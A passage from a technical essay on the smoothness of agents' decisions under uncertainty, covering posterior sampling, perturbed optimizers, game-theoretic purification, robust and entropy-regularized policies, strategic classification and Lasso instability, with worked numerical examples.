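If the expected reward is strictly concave in the action but its curvature has no positive lower bound, the best action varies continuously but need not be Lipschitz. For example, if the expected reward is ya − a⁴/4, the best action is the cube root of y, whose slope grows without bound as y approaches zero.

The softmax rule also satisfies the curvature condition. As Xu explains, the rule results from adding τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, to the objective. For two actions, the entropy has a curvature of at least 4 in the probability p, so the objective has a curvature of at least 4τ. The gradient changes one for one with the reward gap, so h/μ is 1/(4τ), the same choice slope as in the direct calculation.

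In all of these cases the curvature comes from the payoffs or from an added term. The curvature of an expected reward is the average of the curvatures under the different hypotheses, so if the reward is linear in the action under every hypothesis, the expected reward is also linear, whatever the posterior. Uncertainty can add curvature when it is about how strongly an adjustable action works, but not when it is about which of two fixed actions is better.

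### Switching where the agent is nearly indifferent

An agent loses little expected reward when it jumps, because it switches only when the two actions are about equally good. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a small disturbance to the values can change the best action only in situations where the lead over the runner-up is small, close to the boundaries between regions with different best actions. For example, an agent that takes B at q = 0.501, when A is slightly better, gives up an expected reward of 0.002. For decisions over many steps, Schwarzer and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes a reward that differs from the posterior mean by at most r in any situation, its policy is worth at most 2r/(1 − δ) less than the best one. This bound limits the loss of value but not how far the policy itself moves.

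The reply is correct about the agent's expected reward. But the refitter receives the data that the action produces, and the distance d between the data from A and the data from B stays the same even when the agent finds A and B equally attractive.

In the side road example, the drivers' belief can converge even though their behavior doesn't. Suppose the drivers again compare the side road with a main road worth 1/2, but now average all measurements instead of trusting only the latest, and their first estimate is 0.8. They take the side road, its measured value is 0, and the average falls to 0.4. They then avoid it, its measured value is 1, and the average rises to 0.6. The next averages are 0.45, 0.56 and 0.47, and after 100 values the average is 0.498. The belief converges to 1/2, where the drivers are indifferent between the roads, but everybody still takes the side road in one round and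 nobody in the next, so the refitter's measurements alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The drivers underestimate their own loss because they treat the quality of the side road as fixed, when it depends on what they do. As the average approaches 1/2, they expect to lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong road, but each time they all take the side road, they get 0 instead of 1/2.

The reply is stronger where many different agents respond, because they need not all reach a tie at once. Suppose a bank accepts everyone above a threshold, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising one's score costs 1 per point. Applicants less than one point below the threshold move up to it, which leaves a gap just below. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this happens in general when applicants are fully informed. An applicant exactly one point below is indifferent between moving and staying, but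 her choice changes her score by a whole point. If applicants' original scores are spread evenly over ten points and the bank raises the threshold by 0.01, only one applicant in a thousand gives up and falls back. About a tenth of all applicants still move up to the threshold, and end up 0.01 higher. Together these changes shift the data by about 0.002 in Wasserstein-1 distance, or 0.2 per unit of change in the threshold. The population's sensitivity is therefore finite even though individuals jump. This need not hold for a single agent that controls all the data, or for many copies of one agent that share the same belief and face the same choice.

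## Choosing at random by sampling from the belief

An agent can base its behavior on its whole posterior over rewards, not only the mean, by choosing at random. In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one reward from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that reward were true, and draws again for the next choice. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials that compare two treatments. It is usually used to make a learner try options it is unsure about, but it also makes the probability of choosing each action change gradually rather than abruptly as the posterior shifts.

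### From a belief to a probability

Suppose that the agent's belief about the reward gap between two actions is normal with width s, and let g be the mean of this belief. The agent draws a gap g + sZ, where Z is a standard normal random number. If the result is positive it takes the first action, and otherwise the second. The result is positive when Z is above −g/s, so the probability of the first action is

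p = Φ(g/s),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. This curve is steepest at the tie, where its slope is 1/(s√(2π)). The choice slope L is therefore about 0.40/s. If the gap grows from 0 to 0.01, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.504 at s = 1, to 0.54 at s = 0.1, and to 0.84 at s = 0.01.

If the agent has independent beliefs about the two rewards, with widths s₁ and s₂, then s is √(s₁² + s₂²). Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, tested whether people choose this way. Their 31 subjects chose between two options, each paying either a fixed or a varying amount. The choice curve was flatter when both options varied, as posterior sampling predicts, but the difference was small (p = 0.07). A model that also added a bonus for the more uncertain option fitted the choices better than posterior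 sampling alone. Such a bonus does not make behavior smooth by itself, because an agent that maximizes reward plus bonus still switches abruptly between options, but at a different reward gap.

With the two hypotheses from the previous section, posterior sampling takes action A with probability q, so the jump at q = 1/2 disappears. It also never takes the safe action worth 0.6, because that action isn't best under either hypothesis.

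In general, the probability of choosing an action equals the posterior probability that it is the best one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines the method by this property, which is why it is also called probability matching. If new evidence changes the posterior by some total variation distance, the action probabilities change by at most the same distance, however many actions there are, because each one is the posterior probability of the set of rewards for which that action is best.

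A small change in the belief, measured in Wasserstein-1 distance, can still cause a large change in behavior. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the proxy being exactly right and spreads the other half over a wide range of gaps. When the proxy's gap passes from just below zero to just above it, the belief hardly moves in Wasserstein-1 distance, but the probability of the first action jumps by 1/2. Posterior sampling makes behavior smooth only if the belief does not put positive probability on an exact tie.

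Russo and colleagues illustrate how posterior sampling differs from arbitrary randomness. In their example, an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. Posterior sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the third might still be the best and the second almost certainly isn't. A softmax rule would give the second and third almost the same probability, because their estimated success rates are close.

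With two actions, the one with the higher estimated reward always gets at least half the probability. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this is no longer true with more than two. Suppose one action is certain to give a reward of 0.1, and the agent has independent normal beliefs about the rewards of two others, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first action has the highest mean, but the agent chooses it only if both draws are below 0.1, which happens with probability 0.54², or 0.29. The agent chooses each of the others with probability 0.35.

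### Why averaging over noise removes the jump

Posterior sampling with a normal belief is a special case of a more general result. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training neural networks that contain an exact optimizer, such as a program that finds the shortest path. Training requires a useful slope, but the optimizer's output stays constant as its input changes, until it jumps. The method therefore adds noise to the optimizer's input and averages its output.

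Write v for the vector of estimated rewards, and represent each option by a vector y so that its value is y·v. Let y*(v) be the best option, and let Z be noise with a smooth density that is positive everywhere. The average maximizer is

ȳ(v) = E[y*(v + ηZ)],

where η sets the amount of noise. Berthet and colleagues prove that ȳ is Lipschitz with constant

RM/η,

where R is the length of the longest option vector and M depends only on the shape of the noise. Doubling the noise halves the bound.

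This is because the average runs over all perturbed inputs u = v + ηZ. Changing v changes only the weight each u receives, not the function y*(u), which keeps all its jumps. The weights change gradually because the noise has a smooth density. If there are two options, at −1/2 and 1/2, and the noise is standard normal, then R is 1/2 and M is 1, so the bound is 1/(2η), slightly above the exact value of 0.40/η.

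Berthet and colleagues also show that the average maximizer solves a problem with no randomness in it, namely to maximize

y·v − ηΩ(y)

over all mixtures y of the options, where Ω is a convex penalty that depends on the noise. For posterior sampling with two actions, one can work out the penalty directly. The agent behaves as if it chose p to maximize

pg + sφ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the normal density. The second term is a bonus for mixing. It is worth 0.40s at an even split and nothing at p = 0 or p = 1. Its curvature is at least 2.5s, so the earlier bound h/μ again gives a slope of 0.40/s. Sampling thus supplies the curvature that maximizing expected reward lacks, in proportion to the width of the belief.

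Suppose an agent adds independent Gumbel noise, which has cumulative distribution exp(−exp(−x)), multiplied by τ, to the estimated reward of each action and takes the action with the highest total. Its choice probabilities then exactly match softmax with temperature τ. For two actions, the difference between the noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.8τ. A softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 therefore chooses between two actions like a posterior sampler whose belief about their difference in reward has the same shape as that noise difference and a standard deviation of about 0.18.

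The two agents would look the same to an observer who sees only choices made under one belief. Their choices start to differ as evidence accumulates, because the sampler's belief narrows and its choice slope rises, while the softmax temperature stays where the designer set it. However, a belief that rests on more evidence also moves less with each further refit.

Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, use a perturbed optimizer as a policy. Their agent draws a vector of costs from a learned distribution and makes the decision with the lowest cost under that draw. They bound the slope even when the whole shape of the distribution changes with its parameters, as the shape of a posterior can. But training adjusts their distribution to reduce expected cost, so it isn't a posterior, and a distribution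 concentrated entirely on the true average costs would be optimal. Training for performance alone can therefore remove the width that makes the policy smooth.

### Random payoffs in game theory

Game theorists had found the same jumps in models of learning. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponents' past play. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, explain that players' beliefs can converge to an equilibrium while their behavior does not. The drivers who average all their measurements of the side road have this problem.

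Stochastic fictitious play, which Fudenberg and Kreps introduced in 1993, adds a random shock to each player's payoffs in every round. The probability of each action then changes gradually with the player's belief, and behavior can converge as well. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence for four classes of games, including zero-sum games. But Benaïm and Hirsch showed that stochastic fictitious play fails to converge to equilibrium in a three-player version of matching pennies.

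Hofbauer and Sandholm rely on a theorem about a single player whose payoffs receive random shocks. If the shocks have a positive density everywhere and the resulting choice probabilities are continuously differentiable in the payoffs, the player chooses exactly like one who receives no shocks but picks a vector of probabilities y to maximize expected payoff minus a penalty V(y). This penalty becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero. The converse is false, because with four or more actions no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices of a player whose penalty is −Σ ln yᵢ. Some penalties therefore make behavior smooth without corresponding to any belief of fixed shape around the estimated rewards, though a penalty may also have a worst-case interpretation.

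In *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (2005), Hofbauer and Sandholm compare these shocks to the ones John Harsanyi used in 1973 to explain mixed strategies, an explanation economists call purification. In a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between several actions and so has no reason to keep to the required probabilities. Harsanyi supposed that each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly and that only that player sees the fluctuation. Each player then almost always has a single best action and takes it without randomizing. The opponents can't see the fluctuations, so to them the player seems to randomize with nearly the equilibrium probabilities.

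The 2005 paper applies the idea to large populations, such as drivers choosing routes through a road network. Each driver occasionally reconsiders, receives an independent shock, and takes the route that then looks best. The population's expected response changes smoothly, even though each driver maximizes exactly after the shock.

### Where the randomness comes from

The same formula can describe both an agent that samples deliberately and a population of exact maximizers whose choices only look random from outside. But the source of the randomness affects whether it will persist as agents become more capable.

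If an agent deliberately samples from its posterior, its choice slope depends on the width of its belief, not on how well it computes. A highly capable agent can therefore respond smoothly while it is unsure about the reward. However, unless the actions are exactly tied, it would get more expected reward from a single choice by taking the action it rates higher. An agent that cares only about expected reward has no reason to sample unless sampling helps it learn, so a designer would otherwise have to build the sampling in.

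A population can also respond smoothly because its members have different private evidence. Suppose every agent maximizes expected reward but observes the gap in proxy reward between two actions with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. Each agent switches actions when the gap it observes passes a threshold. The share of agents taking the first action then changes by at most 0.40/σ per unit of change in the true gap. This limit grows without bound as σ approaches zero. If all the agents see the same noisy reading, the whole population switches together because the errors no longer average out.

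Lasting differences between agents can have the same effect without any errors. Suppose drivers also value the scenery on the side road differently, with values spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2. A rise of 0.01 in the road's estimated quality then attracts another 2.5% of the drivers. Making the drivers more capable would not make this response more abrupt, but replacing them with identical copies of one agent would.

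### Applicants who face a cutoff

Differences between agents do not always help. Among the fully informed applicants that Jagadeesan and colleagues study, everyone who moves stops exactly at the cutoff, because going further would take more effort and bring no benefit. Applicants therefore bunch at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it.

If moving is harder for some applicants than for others, different people move, but they still stop at the cutoff. If applicants only approximately maximize their payoff, some may end up above the cutoff, which spreads out the crowd. But Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the stretch just below the cutoff stays empty, because anyone who stopped there would have made the effort to move and still been rejected.

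In the earlier example with scores spread over ten points, such a population still had a finite sensitivity in Wasserstein-1 distance. But a tenth of the applicants are exactly at the threshold, so even a tiny change in the threshold alters the distribution by about 0.1 in total variation distance. This matters if the bank's loss counts wrong decisions, because that loss is not convex and changes abruptly when a candidate threshold passes the applicants gathered there. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example in which the distribution map is Lipschitz but no stable classifier exists.

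Their result about people who never react has a similar cause. Suppose applicants with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, and the bank starts with the threshold that would be best if nobody moved. Most applicants who move up to it are unqualified, so refitting raises the threshold to exclude them. Only people who never react then remain just below the new threshold, and the bank can classify them better by lowering it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, refitting converged when everyone reacted, but oscillated widely when even a very small share did not.

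Under noisy response, with a private normal error of standard deviation σ in each applicant's target, some applicants stop short and others overshoot, so the crowd spreads out and the gap fills. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that changing the classifier from θ to θ′ then changes the distribution by at most

‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ)

in total variation distance. At σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.001 in the threshold changes the distribution by at most 0.005, compared with about 0.1 for the fully informed applicants in the ten-point example. The reason is the same as for the average maximizer. Applicants respond to the classifier they perceive, so their responses can't change by more than the distribution of perceived classifiers does.

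This model also satisfies a condition that Jagadeesan and colleagues call aggregate smoothness. Under this condition, the error rate of a candidate classifier θ′ on the data that θ produces has a derivative with respect to θ′, and that derivative changes continuously with both classifiers. A locally stable classifier then exists, meaning one that small adjustments cannot improve to first order on the data it produces. The condition still holds when people who never react are added. In the simulation, noise with a variance of 0.1 reduced the large oscillations. The bound also gives a finite sensitivity in Wasserstein-1 distance, but the convergence theorem requires a strongly convex loss and a sensitivity below γ/β.

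The lack of a visible break in credit scores fits this model, as do the exam scores after New York reformed its grading. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite Yelp, which rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star. Restaurants have a reason to post fake reviews that push them over a rounding threshold, but the distribution of ratings shows no significant break at the thresholds. Such data can't identify the cause of the smoothness. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cutoffs and look at more than the credit score.

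A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight gives more direct evidence. Participants used an app that resembled a digital lender's, and earned a reward if the app guessed that they had a high income. When they could see the weights in the decision rule, they tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but their responses still varied widely. When they could not see the weights, they often moved in the wrong direction. We cannot tell from the experiment whether a more capable agent would make similar errors.

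The assumed response also affects how strict the bank should be. Social burden is the average cost that a qualified applicant must incur to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare models in which applicants never spend more than acceptance is worth, and lowering the threshold never causes an accepted applicant to be rejected. Among these models, under mild further assumptions, a bank that expects fully informed applicants chooses the highest threshold and so imposes the greatest burden. If cost equals the distance moved, noisy response leads to a strictly lower burden, and in their simulations the burden fell further as σ increased. This result requires the error to affect the target. If it affected the final features directly, some applicants would spend more than acceptance is worth.

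### Many copies that share one draw

These smooth responses are averages over many draws. A single round of data tends to look more like the average when it contains more independent draws.

Suppose the measured quality of the side road is one minus the share of drivers who take it. The drivers' belief about its quality has mean 0.51 and width 0.1, and the main road is worth 0.5. A driver who uses posterior sampling then takes the side road with probability 0.54. If 10,000 drivers make independent draws, about 54% take it, and its measured quality is close to 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

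Now suppose one navigation service makes a single draw and sends every driver the same way. With probability 0.54, all drivers take the side road and its measured quality is 0. Otherwise, none of them take it and its measured quality is 1. The average over draws is still 0.46 and still changes smoothly with the belief, but a refitter that uses only this round gets either 0 or 1. Lowering the estimate from 0.51 to 0.50 changes the probability of each outcome by four percentage points, but the possible outcomes are still 0 and 1.

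The convergence theorem assumes that the refitter sees the whole distribution D(θ), which here is a mixture of the two outcomes. A refitter could approximate this by keeping the proxy fixed for many rounds, with a new draw in each, and pooling the data, or more services could make separate draws. With 100 services of equal size, the standard deviation of the measured quality is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for one service.

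If there is only one service, it needs a new draw in every round. If it reuses the same random number z, it takes the side road whenever g + sz is positive. It is then an exact maximizer with a shifted switching point, and pooling more rounds won't make its response smooth.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem in which many agents explore an environment together and share one posterior. In one of their examples, each agent must pick one of several routes that have the same expected reward but differ in uncertainty. A deterministic rule that favors uncertain options sends every agent down the most uncertain route, so extra agents add little information. Independent draws from the posterior spread the agents out. But if an agent makes a new draw at every step, it may go left, then right, and never reach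 the end of a route.

Seed sampling solves this by giving each agent its own random seed, which the agent keeps, so its draw changes only when the shared posterior changes. Agents therefore differ from each other, but each follows a consistent plan. In a refitting loop, this would work like deliberately introduced purification. Each agent would still switch abruptly, but the independent seeds would spread out the switching points, so a large population would respond smoothly.

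Copies with independent seeds can still share errors and beliefs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies decision-makers that rely on the same model and may all reject the same person. If most seeds would lead to the right decision on a typical training sample, running the model again with new seeds makes it less likely that every copy is wrong, but an error that most seeds share would remain. Similarly, posterior samplers with separate seeds still share a belief, so a refit that shifts this belief changes all their choice probabilities in the same direction.

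Language models may also fail to randomize independently when they should. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) identifies shared inputs as one obstacle. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes coordination game experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which language models' choices stayed as similar as before even when the payoffs rewarded choosing differently. Human players in the same position did choose differently from each other.

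## Optimizing for the worst case over a set of rewards

A robust optimizer has only an uncertainty set of rewards that it considers possible, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set. A posterior sampler randomizes because it was designed to, but a robust optimizer may randomize because this improves its worst case. Randomizing between two actions can help because a reward that is bad for one need not be as bad for the other. Whether the resulting behavior is smooth depends on the shape of the set.

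### From a set of rewards to a penalty

Take a single decision. Let R(a) be the agent's estimate of the reward for action a, which lies at the center of the uncertainty set, and let U be the set of deviations u from this estimate that the agent guards against. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), its expected reward under the deviation u is Σ p(a)[R(a) + u(a)]. Only the second term depends on u, so the worst case is

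Σ p(a)R(a) + min Σ p(a)u(a) = Σ p(a)R(a) − max Σ (−p(a))u(a),

where the minimum and the maximum run over all u in U. The support function of a set gives, for each direction v, the largest value that Σ v(a)u(a) reaches in the set, which measures how far the set extends in that direction. The last term above is the support function of U in the direction −p. Guarding against every reward in the set is therefore the same as maximizing the central reward minus a penalty. The penalty depends on the policy and on the set, but not on the estimate R.

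Suppose that two actions have estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the agent guards against all errors u₁ and u₂ in these estimates for which √(u₁² + u₂²) is at most 0.2. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its worst case is its estimated expected reward minus a penalty of 0.2√(p² + (1 − p)²). Always taking the first action has a worst case of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An even split has a lower estimated expected reward, 0.55, but its penalty is only 0.141, so its worst case is 0.409. The worst case is highest at p = 0.69, where it is 0.418.

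For this policy, the worst deviation lowers the first reward by 0.182 and the second by 0.082, which leaves both actions worth 0.418 and the agent indifferent between them. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, explain that such indifference is a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. Here the players are the agent and an imagined adversary who picks the reward. The agent still has a reason to keep to 0.69, because a different policy would have a different worst case.

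### How the shape of the set affects the choice

Let g be the gap between the two estimated rewards. Up to a constant, the agent maximizes pg minus the penalty. The table gives the solution for four designs. When g is negative, the two actions swap roles.

| What the agent guards against | Penalty | Probability of the first action, for g > 0 | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward is off by up to ρ (equal intervals) | ρ | 1 | unlimited, at g = 0 |
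| The absolute deviations add up to at most ρ (ℓ1 ball) | ρ max(p, 1 − p) | 1/2 if g < ρ, 1 if g > ρ | unlimited, at g = ρ |
| The squared deviations add up to at most ρ² (ℓ2 ball) | ρ√(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1/2 + g/(2√(2ρ² − g²)) if g ≤ ρ, otherwise 1 | 1/ρ |
| The set behind an entropy penalty | τ[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] | 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)) | 1/(4τ) |

With equal intervals, the worst case lowers both rewards by ρ. This penalty is the same for every policy, so however large ρ is, the agent behaves like an exact maximizer and its choice jumps at g = 0. If the intervals have different half-widths ρ₁ and ρ₂, the penalty is pρ₁ + (1 − p)ρ₂. This is linear in p, so the choice still jumps, but at g = ρ₁ − ρ₂.

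With the ℓ1 ball, the worst case subtracts all of ρ from the reward of the more likely action. Once p is above one half, each further unit of probability adds g to the worst-case expected reward and subtracts ρ from it. The agent therefore chooses each action with probability 0.5 while the gap is below ρ, and always chooses the better action once the gap exceeds ρ. At ρ = 0.1, p is 0.5 for a gap of 0.099 and 1 for a gap of 0.101. As with the safe action in the earlier example, caution replaces one large jump with two smaller ones.

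With the ℓ2 ball, the best p satisfies

g = ρ(2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²),

and solving for p gives the formula in the table. At ρ = 0.1, the probability is 0.54 for a gap of 0.01, 0.69 for 0.05 and 0.91 for 0.09. It reaches 1 at a gap of 0.1 and stays there. The slope is 0.35/ρ at the tie and rises to 1/ρ just before the agent becomes certain, whereas softmax and posterior sampling respond most strongly at the tie. The bound h/μ from the section on expected reward gives the same maximum, because the penalty has a curvature of at least ρ and the gradient changes one for one with the gap.

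The difference between these sets comes from their corners. If the worst deviation is at a corner, it usually stays the worst when the agent shifts a little probability from one action to the other. While it does, the agent's objective is linear in p, which again pushes p to one end of the range. Equal intervals form a square, and one corner of it is the worst for every policy. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond, with one corner the worst when p is above one half and another when p is below. A disc has no corners, so every change in p changes the worst deviation.

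For a finite list of candidate rewards, the worst case is the same as it would be over all their weighted averages, because no average can be worse for a policy than the worst candidate. Those averages form a shape with corners. The robot in the lava example has a finite list of sampled reward functions, so its set is the kind that produces jumps.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) builds on the general result that if the penalty is strongly convex, the best policy is a Lipschitz function of the estimated rewards. The ℓ2 penalty meets this condition for any number of actions, but its curvature weakens as the number grows. If one action leads ten others that are tied, the slope can reach 10/ρ instead of 1/ρ. Under softmax, the slope for a single leading action never exceeds 1/(4τ), however many alternatives there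 are.

These results require an agent that can randomize. An agent that must pick a single action compares each action's worst case. For the disc, these are R(1) − ρ and R(2) − ρ, so the agent switches abruptly at g = 0 even though the set is round. The worst-case reward must also not depend on which action is drawn. If the imagined adversary could see the drawn action before choosing the reward, that action would always be worth its estimate minus ρ, and randomizing would not help.

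### Decisions over many steps

Derman and colleagues extend the derivation to agents that act over many steps. They first assume that the agent knows how the environment works and that each situation has its own uncertainty set, so a deviation in one situation does not limit deviations elsewhere. The worst-case value of a policy then equals its value in an ordinary problem that subtracts a penalty from the reward in every situation the agent visits. The penalty is the support function of that situation's set, as in the single-decision case.

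The smoothness carries over too, because worst-case values obey the same r/(1 − δ) bound as ordinary optimal values. With two actions and an ℓ2 ball in each situation, a change of at most r in the estimated rewards changes the probability of either action by at most

2r/(ρ(1 − δ)).

At ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, a change of 0.001 in the rewards can move a probability by up to 0.1.

If the sets are separate for each action as well as for each situation, they are intervals again, and Derman and colleagues confirm that some deterministic policy is then optimal. They timed policy evaluation with such sets on a grid of 25 squares. It took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds when they solved the worst-case problem directly, and the values agreed. The test supports the equivalence, but an agent with these sets would still jump between actions when they tie. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision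 Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) later used the equivalence in learning algorithms.

An agent may also be unsure how its actions affect the environment. Derman and colleagues show that the penalty then has a second term, which grows with the size of the values the agent expects. Refitting the proxy would change those values, so it would affect the agent through the penalty as well as through the estimated rewards.

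Separate sets are a poor fit when the same unknown affects rewards in many places. The unknown weight on lava is the same wherever there is lava, but with separate sets, the worst case could include lava that is disastrous in one place and harmless in the next. For a shared unknown, the single-decision derivation works with visit counts instead of probabilities, since a policy's value is linear in them too. The penalty is then the support function of the whole reward set.

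This penalty can curve only in directions where the uncertain part of the reward differs between policies. If two routes cross the same amount of lava, uncertainty about lava affects both equally, so their penalties are the same. However uncertain the agent is about lava, it will still switch abruptly between the routes when one's known reward overtakes the other's.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, also work with visit counts, but start from the penalty instead of the set. For any convex penalty on the counts, they prove that

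best penalized reward = min over R′ of [best attainable reward under R′ + price of replacing R by R′].

The adversary may now choose any reward R′, but moving away from the estimate R counts against it by an amount that the penalty determines. The best policy under the penalty is provably an optimal policy, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. A smooth robust optimizer therefore maximizes a reward exactly. Under that reward, the optimizer is indifferent between several actions, and the reward changes with the estimate so that the optimizer stays indifferent.

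By the theorem, Hofbauer and Sandholm's penalty −Σ ln yᵢ has a worst-case interpretation, even where no random payoff shocks can reproduce it. So does the penalty that reproduces posterior sampling. Constant and convex piecewise linear penalties have one too, but they leave jumps in the agent's behavior. An agent's robustness to some set of rewards is therefore no evidence that it responds smoothly, unless one also knows the shape of the set or the adversary's penalty for changing the rewards.

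Husain and colleagues tested the robustness directly on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a running robot. They trained agents on altered rewards, with different amounts of entropy penalty, and scored them on the original rewards. On both tasks, some penalty improved scores, but too much lowered them. They did not measure how much small changes in the reward changed the policies.

### The reward sets behind entropy and KL penalties

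The most common penalties in reinforcement learning are negative entropy, which leads to softmax, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy d. The KL penalty is

τ Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/d(a)),

which is zero when the agent follows the reference policy and grows as it departs from it. If d gives all actions the same probability, the two penalties differ only by a constant and lead to the same choices.

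Derman and colleagues derive the entropy penalty from intervals of possible rewards. In their version, the reward for action a deviates by at least τ ln(1/p(a)), with no upper limit, so the worst case is a bonus that is larger for less likely actions. Fixed intervals would produce jumps, which these intervals avoid only because they change with the policy. This makes them hard to accept as a description of the agent's uncertainty, since the rewards it considers possible should not depend on how often it takes an action.

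Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe a different set of rewards for the same penalty. It contains the rewards that are not too far below the original, on average over the situations the policy visits, so an adversary can concentrate its changes where the agent goes most often. Eysenbach and Levine warn that an agent with an entropy penalty is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on.

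Brekelmans and colleagues trace this odd conclusion to the missing reference policy. Without one, the worst-case deviation for action a is −τ ln p(a), which is never negative, so the agent guards only against rewards that are higher than the estimate. The estimate itself is not in the set. With a reference policy, the set for a single decision becomes

all deviations u for which Σ d(a) exp(−u(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

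This set contains u = 0 and is the same for every policy. Its support function is exactly the KL penalty. An agent with this penalty is therefore a robust optimizer in the full sense, because the set of rewards it guards against is fixed.

With the earlier rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.73. The worst case lowers the first reward by 0.038 and raises the second by 0.062, which makes both actions worth 0.562. An adversary bound by this set has to balance a reduction for one action with an increase for another, whereas with the disc it can lower every reward at once. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated grid with a prize worth 5 and water that gives a reward of −1 for each step. Next to the prize, the worst case lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for the moves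 up and down.

The formula also limits the fall in reward that the agent guards against. The reward for action a can fall by at most τ ln(1/d(a)), and it approaches that bound only if other rewards rise without limit. With two equally likely actions, the bound is 0.69τ for each. If the reference policy takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, the bounds are 0.11τ and 2.3τ, so the agent allows for much larger overestimates of the reward for the unusual action. It chooses the two actions equally often only when the unusual action's estimated reward is 2.2τ higher. The choice probabilities change fastest at that difference instead of at a tie in estimated reward, but the choice slope there is still 1/(4τ).

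As τ falls, the set shrinks and its boundary bends more sharply. Brekelmans and colleagues plot this for rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the region becomes almost rectangular as the policy becomes almost deterministic. The set has no true corner at any positive τ, so the response remains Lipschitz. But when τ is near zero, the set is close to the square of equal intervals, and the response is close to a jump.

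Another common penalty is based on Tsallis entropy, τ(Σ p(a)² − 1)/2. With two actions, the probability p = 1/2 + g/(2τ) rises linearly with the gap g until it reaches 1 at g = τ. Like the ℓ2 ball, this penalty lets the agent stop randomizing when the gap is large, whereas softmax always randomizes.

### Lasso and ridge regression

Statisticians met the same problem in linear regression, where an analyst predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, suppose that errors may have distorted the feature data. (This is Huan Xu, not the author of *The Policy Cliff*.) If the column of data for feature i may be wrong by a vector of length up to cᵢ, the weights x with the smallest worst-case error are those that minimize

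length of the residuals + Σ cᵢ|xᵢ|.

The worst distortion of each column points in the direction that lengthens the residuals the most, so their effects add up. With equal cᵢ, this is the Lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The usual version squares the length of the residuals, but the two versions are equivalent after a change in the size of the penalty.

The Lasso therefore solves a robust problem, but Xu and colleagues prove that it is not stable. They measure stability by removing one data point, refitting, and finding the largest change in the error on any possible point. As the number of data points N grows, this change need not shrink for the Lasso, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/N for ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared weights.

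The proof uses a tie between equally good solutions. Suppose that every feature appears in two identical copies. The Lasso's penalty is the same whichever copy carries the weight, so putting all of it on either copy is equally good. Now add one data point at which the copies differ, with an outcome that the first copy predicts exactly. With this point included, the Lasso can put all the weight on the first copy and have no error there. Without it, putting all the weight on the second copy is still optimal, and the error at the point can be as large as the method ever produces. A single point can decide the tie however many data points there are. Ridge regression would divide the weight evenly between identical copies, because that minimizes the sum of squares, and one extra point would change the division only slightly.

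*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends this result to other methods that set many weights to zero. But worst-case reasoning alone does not cause the instability. Xu and colleagues' Lasso result needs a separate limit on the data errors for each feature. Their earlier paper notes that a single limit on the combined size of all the errors leads instead to a penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights. The separate limits resemble the intervals in the choice between two actions, and the single limit resembles the disc.

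Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, keep the uncertainty set but replace the worst case with an average over the whole set. If Δ is the matrix of data errors, X the data, y the outcomes and β the weights, the squared error is

‖y − Xβ‖² − 2(y − Xβ)·Δβ + ‖Δβ‖².

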